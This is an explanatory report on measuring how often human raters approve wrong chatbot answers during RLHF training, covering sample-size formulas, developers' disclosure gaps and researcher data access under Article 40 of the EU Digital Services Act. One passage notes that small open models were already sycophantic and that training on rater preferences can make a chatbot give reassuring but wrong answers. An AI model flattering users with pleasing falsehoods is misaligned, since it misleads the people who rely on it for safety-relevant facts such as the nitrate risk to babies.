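| Did the error rate rise between model versions? | A random sample for each version, with dates, the source of the prompts and the instructions in force | Whether the questions or the instructions changed along with the model |

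Aggregates are totals and averages that the company calculates itself. A vendor might truthfully report that its raters agree 90 per cent of the time. But raters can agree because they made the same mistake, for example if nine in ten believed a friendly but false paragraph about boiling well water.

A researcher can learn what the developer told raters to value by reading the instructions. To learn whether the instructions changed raters' choices, the researcher also needs comparisons between a correct but plain answer and a wrong but polished one. If raters chose the polished answer more often after the developer revised the instructions to praise engaging replies, the revision is a likely cause.

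Time pressure is harder to study from logs. Raters spend longer on difficult questions and also get more of them wrong, so a simple comparison could make working slowly look like a cause of mistakes. The researcher can partly avoid this by comparing quick and slow judgements by the same rater on similar questions, which is why the request includes the subject and a rater number. A much better test is possible if a vendor changed its time limit on a known date and changed nothing else. Recorded times may also be too long because a rater left the window open during a break.

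### What researchers have asked developers to disclose

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists eleven items that companies should disclose to the public or to auditors when they use RLHF for high-stakes or safety-critical applications. The last column of the table compares each item with the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index (Wan and colleagues).

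| Item | Problem it could reveal | Position of the 13 companies in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining process and data | Biases the model had before raters saw it | Eight disclose nothing about the data's size or make-up |
| Selection and training of raters | Malicious, unrepresentative or incapable raters | No separate indicator, though two cover instructions and labour practices |
| Choice of examples for rating | Unrepresentative or deliberately corrupted examples | No separate indicator |
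| Type of feedback, such as comparisons or scores | Feedback that is too sparse or too simple | No separate indicator |
| Quality checks and consistency between raters | Weak quality control | No separate indicator |
| Reward model's training formula and treatment of disagreement | A formula that misrepresents what raters think | About half describe their training stages and objectives |
| Tests of the reward model | A reward model that favours the wrong things | No separate indicator |
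| Tests of the trained chatbot, including its ability to deceive | Harmful behaviour | Twelve publish capability tests, but only four publish risk tests at release |
| Internal and external audits | Risks the developer missed or kept quiet | Five name the outside parties they hired to assess risk |
| Expected risks and failures | Dangers the developer did not consider | Nine publish a list of risks |
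| Plans for monitoring and correction | Failures that appear after release | Average score of 43% on monitoring after release |

Companies disclose far more about the finished chatbot than about the raters who judged it. The index understates this gap because it has no separate indicator for most of the items on human feedback, so a company loses no points for not disclosing how often its raters disagree.

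OpenAI did not disclose the main sources of new human-made data for its model o3, the instructions, the workers' pay, location and protections, or any outside access to the data, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. OpenAI did say that its training data included material from "human trainers and researchers", but this was too vague to earn the point for describing how it acquires data. Anthropic earned that point for Claude 4 partly by naming data-labelling services and paid contractors, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. But knowing that contractors took part doesn't help much with any of the four questions.

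Both models are now old. Anthropic's *claude fable 5*, the system card for a model released in June 2026, describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. That description is no more useful for studying raters. California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose the sources and owners of their datasets and the number and types of data points, but Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* argues that Anthropic and its peers aren't taking the law seriously. Even a careful disclosure could omit everything about how raters reached their judgements.

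Companies can choose to disclose more, and Wan and colleagues conclude that such choices explain much of the gap between IBM and the lowest scorers.

The eleven items on Casper and colleagues' list are descriptions and reports, not the comparisons themselves. Even if a developer complied with all of them, an outsider still couldn't calculate an approved-but-wrong rate.

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, to find out what researchers need. They examined 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 studied models built by the researchers' own organisation, compared with one of the 18 academic papers. Eight interviewees complained that companies provide too little information about their models.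 One wanted to know how RLHF changes behaviour it never directly trained, but said that without the training data "it's hard to know" what to conclude from a worrying result. The behaviour might have spread from other training, or it might have been in the data. In another case, an author had based explanations on the assumption that a model had gone through RLHF, then learned from several credible sources that it hadn't.

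Bucknall and Trager treat access to training data as a range, from reading the whole dataset to getting a few facts about it from the company. In between, a researcher might be allowed a limited number of queries to check whether a particular text is in the data. Such queries would be useless for measuring raters' errors, since the researcher would have to know the text already. Even a small random sample of full records would reveal much more.

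Their recommendations cover the model's size, the fine-tuning process (the further training that includes RLHF), information about pretraining data, and continued access to older versions, which would help a researcher compare two versions. They don't recommend access to rater logs. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) come a little closer to doing so in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They count fine-tuning datasets among the data that only companies can see, and call for structured access to these datasets and to the logs of deployed systems. They also accept that disclosure may expose companies to legal liability. Neither proposal includes the time a rater spent or the instructions the rater followed, so a researcher who needs those must request them explicitly.

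### Drawing the sample and checking the answers

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a developer's raters approved wrong answers over three months. The population is every comparison the raters made in that period, including those the vendor or developer later threw out. The researcher samples from it at random, giving each comparison the same chance of selection. If the company picks the examples, nobody can calculate how much they differ from the rest.

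Only some of these comparisons will contain a factual claim that an expert can check. If 40 per cent do, the researcher must draw 3,250 comparisons to get 1,300 usable ones. The researcher should write down the rules for what counts as "usable" and "wrong" before seeing any results. The rule for "wrong" might require an error that would matter to the person asking, so that a harmless slip in a date doesn't count the same as an error that endangers a baby.

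Experts then check all the answers in each usable comparison, with more time and better tools than the rater had. They shouldn't know which answer the rater preferred, because knowing might sway them. If they find 260 of the 1,300 preferred answers wrong, the approved-but-wrong rate is 20 per cent.

The experts' time is likely to cost more than the data. If two experts each spend half an hour on each of the 1,300 comparisons, they need 1,300 hours in total. At $90 an hour, the most Meta paid raters for Community Alignment, that comes to $117,000. Medical or legal specialists could cost considerably more.

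### How many comparisons are enough

A random sample gives a slightly different answer each time, so the researcher has to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. For a rate of about 20 per cent and a margin of 3 points either way, the number of independent comparisons is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected rate, 0.20, and d is the margin, 0.03. The figure 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95 per cent, because about 95 per cent of random samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. A standard error is the typical size of the sampling error. The term p × (1 − p), here 0.16, measures how much a yes-or-no result varies. So n = 1.96² × 0.16 / 0.03², which rounds up to 683.

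The expected rate of 20 per cent is only a guess, and a pilot of about a hundred comparisons would improve it. A researcher with no idea of the rate can use 50 per cent, which gives the largest sample this margin can require, 1,068 comparisons. Halving the margin to 1.5 points takes four times as many comparisons.

Once the total number of records is large, it hardly affects how many a researcher needs to sample. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people generated the 133 million exchanges on the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. An exchange isn't necessarily a comparison, but 1,300 records out of that total would be about one in 100,000. A small sample is also safer, because Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons didn't run on this traffic. The company would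 have good reason not to hand over a full copy, and a researcher interested in everyday mistakes could exclude records on that subject.

A sample of 683 is enough if the researcher draws single comparisons at random from the whole batch and wants the rate for that batch alone. It is often better to pick raters at random and take several records from each. This shows whether the mistakes come from a few people or from nearly everyone, and it lets the researcher draw conclusions about the vendor's raters in general. But the researcher learns less from ten judgements by one rater than from ten by different raters, because someone who misunderstands nitrate will probably misjudge other questions about water.

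Statisticians allow for this with a multiplier called the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The number of records per rater is m. The within-rater correlation, ρ, measures how alike one rater's results are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different raters, and 1 if each rater is always right or always wrong. With ten records per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Multiplying 683 by 1.9 gives about 1,300 records, from 130 raters.

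The correlation of 0.1 is also an assumption, and it matters more as the number of records per rater grows. The table shows the total number of records needed for a margin of 3 points, rounded to the nearest ten. The last row uses the median number of comparisons per rater in Community Alignment.

| Records per rater | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 820 | 960 | 1,230 |
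| 10 | 990 | 1,300 | 1,910 |
| 67 | 2,940 | 5,190 | 9,700 |

A few records from many raters are therefore better than many records from a few. At a correlation of 0.1, a study of 68 raters could not reach a 3-point margin of error for raters in general, however many records each one supplied. The request should ask for a pseudonymous rater number in every record, even if the company removes all other identifying fields, because the researcher can't calculate the correlation without it.

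### Telling two versions apart

A researcher who wants to know whether the rate rose from 15 to 20 per cent between two model versions needs a larger sample, since the estimates for both versions are uncertain. The usual formula for the number of comparisons per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 now means that if the versions are really the same, the study will wrongly report a difference 5 per cent of the time. The 0.84 gives the study 80 per cent power, so it will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The square of the first bracket is about 7.85. The second bracket is 0.1275 + 0.16 = 0.2875, and the squared difference is 0.0025. The result is about 903 comparisons per version, or about 1,715 with the same design effect of 1.9. Two samples of 683 independent comparisons each would detect the rise only about 68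 per cent of the time.

Detecting smaller changes takes many more comparisons. To tell 17 per cent from 20 per cent, the researcher needs about 2,626 independent comparisons per version, so a company that checks a few hundred and reports no significant change has given little evidence that nothing changed.

A real difference in the rates may come from the mix of questions rather than from the model. Suppose raters approve wrong answers to 10 per cent of easy questions and 30 per cent of hard ones. If half of the first version's questions were hard, its rate is 20 per cent. If three quarters of the second version's were hard, its rate is 25 per cent, although raters did no worse on either kind. The researcher can correct for this by comparing the versions on similar questions, but only if the records include the prompts and where they came from.

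### Errors that a larger sample won't fix

A researcher who wants to know both what the developer trained on and how well people judge the model's answers should request the records from before filtering, each with a label showing whether it was kept. The final training set is the easiest to supply, but sampling it alone can give a misleading picture of the raters' judgement. Suppose raters make 10,000 comparisons and choose a wrong answer in 2,000 of them. The vendor then discards 2,000 records, half of which contain a wrong choice. The remaining 8,000 include 1,000 wrong choices, so a perfect random sample of them would put the error rate at 12.5 per cent rather than 20. The lower figure accurately describes the training data but understates how often raters chose wrongly. The index's indicator for data size covers only data used in training, so a company with that point may have disclosed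 nothing about the discarded records.

Ties and skipped questions cause similar trouble if the log leaves them out. Suppose raters who must always choose pick the wrong answer in 280 of 1,000 comparisons. The vendor then adds a skip button, and raters use it 200 times, including on 120 of the comparisons they would have got wrong. The error rate falls from 28 per cent to 20 per cent (160 of 800), even though neither the chatbot nor the raters' ability to spot errors has changed. The request should therefore cover every comparison a rater saw, whether or not the rater made a choice.

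Changes in instructions are hardest to deal with when they coincide with a new model version. If the developer introduced the new model on the same day it told raters to put accuracy first, a researcher can't separate the two effects using the logs alone. The researcher could look for a period when raters judged both versions under the same instructions. If there isn't one, the researcher could ask new raters to judge a sample of the old model's answers under the new instructions, though those raters may differ from the original ones. An average across both sets of instructions might not describe the ratings under either set.

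The experts will also make mistakes. If they catch 90 per cent of wrong answers and wrongly reject 5 per cent of right ones, a true rate of 20 per cent will look like 22. That is tolerable, but with a true rate of 5 per cent the same experts would report more than 9, mostly because there are so many right answers to reject by mistake. The researcher can estimate these error rates by mixing in answers whose truth is already settled, and then correct the result:

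Corrected rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the first case this gives (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.20. With 683 independent comparisons, the correction widens the margin of error from 3 points to about 3.7, even if the researcher knows the experts' error rates exactly. The correction also assumes that the experts do as well on real records as on the test answers. They may do worse if they use a chatbot from the same developer, because it could repeat the error they are supposed to catch.

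Experts won't be able to settle some claims even after a thorough check, and they shouldn't have to guess. If they find 260 of 1,300 preferred answers wrong and can't settle another 65, the researcher should report an error rate of 20 to 25 per cent, before allowing for sampling error.

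## Requesting data under the EU Digital Services Act

In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, lets a national regulator order very large online services to give researchers internal data. Lawmakers wrote it with social networks, online marketplaces and search engines in mind, but on 31 August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest services, brought ChatGPT under it. By mid-September 2026, regulators hadn't approved any requests for internal data from any company, so nobody knows yet whether the law covers the preference data used to train a chatbot.

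### Public data and internal data

Article 40 covers only services the Commission has designated as very large. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of its population. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), researchers can get two kinds of data from these services.

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the company and needn't work for a research organisation, so non-profit groups can apply too. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), they must use the data only for research on systemic risks, the broad harms that the DSA requires large services to assess.

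Article 40(4) covers data that the public can't see. To get this data, a researcher must first show a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, that they meet seven conditions. The regulator then grants them the status of vetted researcher, but only for the project in the application. It also sends the company a reasoned request, a formal demand for specified data.

Comparison data and rater logs are internal, so researchers studying raters' mistakes need to request them under Article 40(4). Public data could still help a little. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that Article 40(12) will give researchers a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. If that includes answers, researchers could collect many of them and estimate how often the chatbot is wrong. But it is doubtful whether an answer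 that one user sees in a private conversation counts as public, and researchers still couldn't tell which answers raters had approved.

Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, handles most of the large services because they have their EU base in Ireland. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells researchers applying for internal data to assess first whether public data would meet their needs.

### Who qualifies as a vetted researcher

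Article 40(8) of the DSA sets out the conditions. A more detailed law, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), sets out the procedure and has been in force since 29 October 2025. The second column of the table draws on both laws, and the third applies the conditions to a study of raters.

| Condition | What the applicant supplies | Likely difficulty in a study of raters |
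|---|---|---|
| Affiliation to a research organisation | An employment contract or other proof of a legal tie | Shuts out most journalists and commercial auditors |
| Independence from commercial interests | A declaration for this project | Grants, computing credits or consultancy work from AI companies |
| Disclosure of funding | The funder, the amount, the type of support and how long it lasts | Support from one of OpenAI's competitors |
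| Security, confidentiality and data protection | A list of risks and the measures against them | Prompts can contain personal details, and the data may include trade secrets |
| Necessity and proportionality | Reasons for the fields, the amount and the period requested | Open preference datasets already exist |
| Research on systemic risks in the EU, or on measures against them | A description of the research | A rater's mistake is several steps away from harm to the public |
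| Free publication of the results | A commitment from each researcher | The findings must make sense without confidential instructions |

The DSA borrows its definition of a research organisation from EU copyright law. It covers universities, institutes and other bodies whose main goal is research and which are non-profit, reinvest their profits or have a public-interest mission. The organisation needn't be in the EU, according to the notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Weller also told her audience to expect to need a data management plan, a data protection impact assessment, compliance with the ISO 27001 and 27002 security standards, and a separate application for each platform. A researcher who wanted to compare OpenAI's raters with Google's would therefore have to apply twice.

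Under the necessity condition, the regulator must check whether the applicant has a good reason for asking the company for data that are also available elsewhere. A sceptical official could point to Meta's Community Alignment or Anthropic's HH. The applicant can answer that an error rate measured on either dataset is not reliable evidence about ChatGPT. The sample-size calculation also helps, because a request for 1,300 comparisons with a stated margin of error is easier to defend than a request for all of them.

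An application can fail on several conditions before anyone reaches such questions. One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application website opened. Two of its members had taken part in a European Research Council pilot that discussed the Article 40 procedure in depth. On 19 February 2026, the Irish regulator told the team it had failed five of the seven conditions, according to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). The team hadn't proved its status, written enough about its independence from commercial interests, or adequately shown that it could keep the data secure and confidential. These objections concern the applicants and their paperwork rather than TikTok's data, so a team asking for rater logs could face all of them.

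Those researchers also applied before the Irish regulator had explained its requirements in detail. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026), published the day after the rejection, reported that the regulator had issued guidance on the criteria, security and proportionality in February 2026. Later applicants can use this guidance to avoid submitting an incomplete file.

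### From application to reasoned request

Researchers apply through the DSA data access portal, a website that the Commission runs. Researchers and companies need accounts on it, while regulators can see the applications through AGORA, an information-sharing system linked to the portal. In the application, researchers name the company, describe the data and the planned research, and set out the risks and safeguards. They can also propose how they should get access, for example in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where they can analyse the data but can't take them away.

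A researcher at a Dutch university, for example, can apply to the Dutch regulator, which makes an initial assessment and forwards it with the application to the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base. That second regulator makes the decision. The researcher can also apply to it directly, but Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, encourages researchers in the EU to apply through their own country's regulator because it expects many applications. Coimisiún na Meán accepts documents only in English or Irish. OpenAI serves its European users through an Irish company, so Coimisiún na Meán should be the regulator that decides on requests for ChatGPT data.

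The deciding regulator has 80 working days from the application's submission to issue a reasoned request or explain why it can't. It can take longer if it gives its reasons and a new date. An application submitted through the portal in mid-January 2027 would be due a decision around mid-May. If OpenAI objected to the request and the regulator agreed to mediation, this could add another 65 working days and delay access until at least mid-August. Researchers studying a particular model version should plan for OpenAI having possibly replaced it by then. They should also ask OpenAI early to keep the records, although a letter from them can't oblige it to.

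Each company must publish a data catalogue that describes the data it holds and how it organises them, to help researchers decide what to request. The catalogue should cover in particular the risks the company has identified and its measures against them. The European Commission has said that catalogues needn't be complete and that researchers may request data not listed in them. If OpenAI listed search statistics but nothing about its raters, for example, a researcher could still request preference data, describing them from published knowledge of how developers collect them.

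Other companies' catalogues give little reason to expect this one to be very useful. Weller called the existing ones underdeveloped and highly superficial. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, compared them and found that Meta and Google mostly link to datasets and tools they already offered, while TikTok, Amazon and Temu provide tables of mostly numerical measures. The online fashion retailer Zalando offered the widest range, including documents on content moderation and the results of A/B tests, which compare versions of a feature by showing them to different users. A chatbot developer could follow Zalando's example and list its tests of new model versions.

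A reasoned request must specify the data, the research topic, when access begins and ends, and the technical and legal conditions. The regulator publishes an overview of each request on the portal, so if it ever approves a request for a chatbot's comparison data, other researchers will be able to see how the successful team described the data. The Irish law firm Matheson points out in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that the regulator must keep overseeing the researchers and can end their access if they no longer meet the conditions.

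### Whether model training belongs to a search service

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine because it can search the web and the DSA has no separate category for chatbots. The search function had 120.4 million average monthly users in the EU by OpenAI's October 2025 count, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), and 159.1 million when it was designated. Both numbers are far above the threshold for designation.

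OpenAI has a few months to prepare, but sources differ on the deadline. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that its new duties start in January 2027, and Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* also gives January. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the end of December, and MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gives the end of November. The DSA gives a company four months from the Commission's notice, which fits the December and January dates but not the November one.

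Many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search. Whether researchers can study the training behind them depends on the meaning of "related systems" in Article 34 of the DSA, which requires a company to assess the systemic risks arising from its service and its related systems. Article 40(4) gives researchers access to data for studying those risks. If training on human preferences counts as a related system of ChatGPT's search service, researchers may be able to obtain the preference comparisons used in that training.

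Vermeulen and Lemoine believe there is a case for treating the whole chat function as a related system. They add that even if this fails, Article 34 allows a broader look at ChatGPT, because the design of a general-purpose model, "from training data to output ranking", affects the information people receive. The technical argument is that a traditional search engine returns a list of links, whereas ChatGPT reads the pages and writes an answer. How confidently it writes, what it leaves out and whether it contradicts the user depend partly on what raters preferred during training. If raters rewarded reassuring answers about well water, the chatbot may give such answers whether or not it has searched the web.

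OpenAI could reply that the designation rests on search alone. Vermeulen and Lemoine themselves compare it with the Commission's designation of Snapchat, which covers its social network but not its messaging service. Training also takes place before anyone in the EU asks a question, and the resulting model serves programmers and businesses that never use ChatGPT's search. If everything that shapes a model counts as related to every service that uses it, "related" has almost no limit. OpenAI could add that the EU regulates the training of general-purpose models in another law, the AI Act.

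The Snapchat comparison is weaker than it looks because the model that writes ChatGPT's ordinary answers also appears to write its search answers, whereas messages between friends don't determine which public posts Snapchat shows. It would be hard to assess the accuracy of the search answers without considering how OpenAI trained the model to write them. The objection about limits is more serious. A researcher can best answer it by limiting the request to a model version that ChatGPT users received, and to comparisons of answers that drew on web pages and dealt with subjects such as health or elections.

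The designation doesn't settle whether the service includes the systems used to train ChatGPT's model. Search Engine Journal describes the decision as designating "ChatGPT itself", and Vermeulen and Lemoine observe that it doesn't appear to separate the different functions. This supports a broad reading, but a regulator could accept that ChatGPT is a single service and still decide that the training systems are not part of it.

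OpenAI might have to raise this objection in court. The delegated regulation lets a company ask for changes to a reasoned request only if it doesn't have access to the data or if sharing them would create a significant vulnerability. Neither ground covers a dispute over whether a system is related. Matheson advises that a company which believes a researcher is entitled to no data at all may need to appeal under Irish broadcasting law as soon as it receives the request, and that the time limits are tight. The first request for preference data could therefore lead to a court ruling on what a chatbot's related systems are.

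### Connecting raters' mistakes to a systemic risk

Regulators can approve a study only if it would contribute to understanding systemic risks in the EU or to assessing the measures taken against them. A study that would only improve chatbots doesn't qualify. The systemic risks covered by the DSA include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights (such as consumer protection and the rights of the child), elections, public debate, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

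The well-water example fits public health and the protection of minors, since nitrate is dangerous to babies. An applicant would have to set out four steps: raters approve wrong health answers at some rate, training on their choices makes such answers more common, ChatGPT gives them to people in the EU, and some of those people act on them. Comparison data provide direct evidence only for the first step. OpenAI could dispute the second by citing Yang and colleagues' finding that small open models were already sycophantic before any training on comparisons. The applicant could answer that checking whether this also holds for ChatGPT requires OpenAI's own records and models.

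It is unclear how much of this chain an applicant must prove. Matheson calls the judgement about whether research contributes to understanding systemic risks inherently complex. The best guide so far is the Commission's December 2025 decision against the social network X, which had turned down researchers who couldn't show beyond doubt that they would use the data solely to study systemic risks. According to *Digital Services Act* (2026), an article on the German news site Netzpolitik, the Commission rejected that standard, and researchers don't have to prove that the data could serve no other purpose. The decision concerned public data, and regulators may want more proof before they release a company's internal records. But access to both kinds of data serves much the same purpose, and neither requires proof of harm in advance.

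A second approach avoids much of the chain, because the DSA also lets researchers study whether a company's measures against risk work. If OpenAI tells the Commission that human feedback makes ChatGPT's health answers safer, examining the quality of that feedback directly tests the measure. The share of unsafe health answers that raters approved would then be relevant even if no one had shown that those approvals made ChatGPT worse. A researcher should therefore look for any mention of human feedback in OpenAI's risk reports and catalogue before choosing how to frame the request. The delegated regulation requires companies to update their catalogues to reflect their risk assessments, so the catalogue could be the first place to find one.

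Applicants may also have to explain why raters outside the EU matter, since OpenAI may employ many or most of its raters there. The DSA covers risks in the EU wherever a company produced the data, and a rater in Nairobi or Ohio who approves a false answer can affect what someone in Lyon reads.

### Whether comparisons and instructions count as data

Neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines "data" for Article 40. The regulation defines only personal data, by reference to EU privacy law. Annabell argues that companies can exploit this gap by treating data as tidy, numerical, ready-made datasets. She studied ten submissions to the Commission's consultation of late 2024, which covered 15 of the 25 services then designated. Booking.com and Amazon argued that data should mean only raw quantitative datasets. X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta said companies shouldn't have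 to create data they don't already have, for example by building new logging systems.

Amazon's and X's positions combined would leave researchers with almost no data. Amazon's definition alone would damage a study of raters, because the choices, times and rater numbers would count as numerical records but the written reasons and the instructions might not.

Recital 13 of the delegated regulation supports a wider meaning. Recitals explain a law's purpose and create no duties of their own, but regulators use them to interpret its articles. Recital 13 gives examples of data that researchers can request and states that these "may evolve in the future". Many of the examples, such as advertising prices and the quantities of goods sold, have no counterpart in chatbot training, but three come closer to having one.

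The recital mentions "comments or other engagements", which would plausibly include ChatGPT users' thumbs-up votes and their choices when the chatbot offers two answers. It also mentions data on "the testing of new features prior to their deployment", including A/B tests. Paid raters' comparisons of answers from two versions of a model are similar to these tests, especially if OpenAI uses the results to decide which version to release. Comparisons collected only to train the reward model fit less well, because they are used to build the product rather than test it.

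The recital's nearest equivalent to rater instructions is in the part on content moderation, which covers "data on algorithmic or other content moderation systems and processes, including changelogs" (records of revisions). Moderators' guidelines tell workers which posts to remove, and rater instructions tell workers which answers to prefer, so dated versions of either show how a company's standards changed. Unlike moderators, who judge what users have written, raters shape what the model will write. The recital doesn't mention training data, human feedback or instructions to raters.

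Article 15 of the delegated regulation gives researchers a better argument for obtaining the raters' instructions. A company that must provide data must also provide whatever researchers need to understand them, "such as codebooks, changelogs and architectural documentation". A codebook explains what the values in a dataset mean, and the instructions do the same for comparisons. Without them, a researcher can't tell whether "A better than B" meant more accurate, more polite or closer to company policy. On this argument, a regulator that grants access to the comparisons should normally also grant access to the instructions. The article makes an exception for documents that would expose a significant vulnerability in the service, but the company must then notify the regulator and, where possible, offer other information instead.

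The next table shows what a researcher could hope to get under each reading of the law. The broad reading treats the chat function and the training of its model as related systems. The narrow reading covers only search and the training that directly affects search answers. No regulator or court has ruled on either reading.

| Records | Broad reading | Narrow reading | Further obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
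| Comparisons of answers based on web pages | Within reach | Probably within reach | OpenAI may not store them separately |
| Comparisons of other chat answers | Within reach | Probably out of reach | Each subject still needs a link to a systemic risk |
| Rater instructions | Within reach | Only the parts used for search answers | The exception for vulnerabilities |
| Rater logs that OpenAI holds | Within reach | Only for search answers | Protection of raters' personal data |
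| Rater logs that only a vendor holds | Doubtful | Doubtful | OpenAI can claim it has no access to them |
| ChatGPT users' votes on answers | Within reach | Only for search answers | Users' conversations are private |

Access to logs held by a vendor is the least certain, because Article 40 applies to data held by the company that provides the designated service, and a vendor that recruits raters isn't such a company. If OpenAI said it lacked the records, the regulator would have to check whether it had given good grounds and whether the lack of access was permanent or temporary. A contract that let OpenAI demand the logs from its vendor would suggest that it could get them. But if the vendor never recorded how long raters spent, or has deleted the records, researchers can't obtain them under any reading of Article 40. Meta's objection to creating new data is strongest in this case.

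The broad reading seems to describe how ChatGPT works more accurately, since the same training affects answers with and without a web search. The narrow reading is still the safer basis for a first application, because a regulator could approve the request without deciding the status of the whole chat function. The data would cover fewer kinds of question, but a random sample of search answers on health would be enough to estimate a useful approved-but-wrong rate for that subject.

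### Developers that the law doesn't reach

Article 40 applies to services, not AI models, so a developer can build one of the world's most capable models and have no duties under it. After the decisions of August 2026, there were 28 designated services. *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook* (Brandstätter and Tar, 2026) reported that ChatGPT was the first standalone AI service among them. The law therefore did not cover the standalone chatbots of Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek at that point. It also did not cover the 133 million exchanges that Anthropic's contractors generated, which are the sort of material a researcher would want.

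These companies could come under the law later. The Verfassungsblog article, published before ChatGPT's designation, argues for a functional test under which a chatbot that finds and combines information for the user should count as a search engine, even if it doesn't return a list of links. The Commission now treats ChatGPT as a search engine. Another chatbot would still need both a search function and 45 million monthly users in the EU. A developer that mainly sells its model to other businesses may never have a service of its own that large.

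Google, Meta and X are partly covered because they have built AI features into services that the Commission has already designated. A researcher could ask Google how raters judged AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. The case that AI Overviews belongs to a search engine is stronger than the case for ChatGPT's ordinary conversations. Data on Google's separate Gemini chatbot would be harder to get through the designation of Google Search, because the researcher would have to show that the same rater comparisons helped to train both products.

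This patchy coverage limits what researchers can learn through the law even if the broad reading prevails. A study could estimate how often OpenAI's raters approved wrong answers but could not compare that rate with Anthropic's, and the public might wrongly conclude that the only company studied had the worst raters.

### Applications and decisions so far

Regulators had received 49 applications for internal data by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and topics included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. The next day, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quoted a Commission official as saying that no researcher had yet obtained access. Some time after the Irish guidance of February, Matheson wrote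 that Coimisiún na Meán had not yet used its power to issue a reasoned request.

In her talk, which Bruns wrote up on 16 September 2026, Weller said that regulators had not yet approved anyone, and that they go through several rounds of questions with applicants before considering approval. The 80-working-day limit is therefore a poor guide to when a researcher will get data. The lack of approvals doesn't prove that the law has failed, since the procedure was less than a year old and regulators were still writing their guidance.

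Contrary to this record, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on 4 September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Berlin, was already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* says that the organisation sent a request to the German regulator in the first week of the new rules, asking how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the AI Overview. It doesn't say that anyone had granted the request. Weller reported no approvals nearly two weeks after Vermeulen and Lemoine's article, so the evidence indicates that AlgorithmWatch had applied for access but didn't yet have it.

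AlgorithmWatch's application is still the closest precedent for a study of chatbots, because it concerns generated answers inside a search engine. However, it covers what users do after reading an answer, not how Google trained the model that wrote it. AlgorithmWatch had made one earlier request, on 17 February 2024, about chatbots and the European Parliament elections, but the detailed rules didn't come into force until 20 months later, long after the elections.

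### Enforcement against X

The Commission has been much more active on public data. *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) reports that in December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the DSA, including €40 million for failing to give researchers access. X had approved only 4.7 per cent of the requests it received. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains that the part of the decision on researcher access concerns only Article 40(12), which X repeatedly confused with Article 40(4). The access X did offer was equivalent to a commercial package that anyone could buy for $5,000 or more a month.

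The Commission's reasoning is useful beyond that case. The Commission treated a wait of more than two months as undue delay and found that X can't require researchers to pay, belong to an institution or be in the EU to get access. It also found that companies can't use their terms of service to impose a general ban on eligible researchers scraping (automatically collecting) public pages. X had until early March 2026 to change its system. The online marketplace AliExpress avoided a similar outcome by offering commitments, including on access to public data, which the Commission made binding in June 2025. In October 2025 the Commission also reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over access to public data.

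Researchers have also gone to court. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit organisation, access to an unlimited quantity of public data until 30 June for a study of the Hungarian elections. In *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) write that the ruling treats access under Article 40(12) as a right that researchers can enforce themselves, in the country where they are based. The organisation had lost an earlier case over the German elections because it waited too long. German courts may refuse an urgent order if the applicant has waited more than one or two months.

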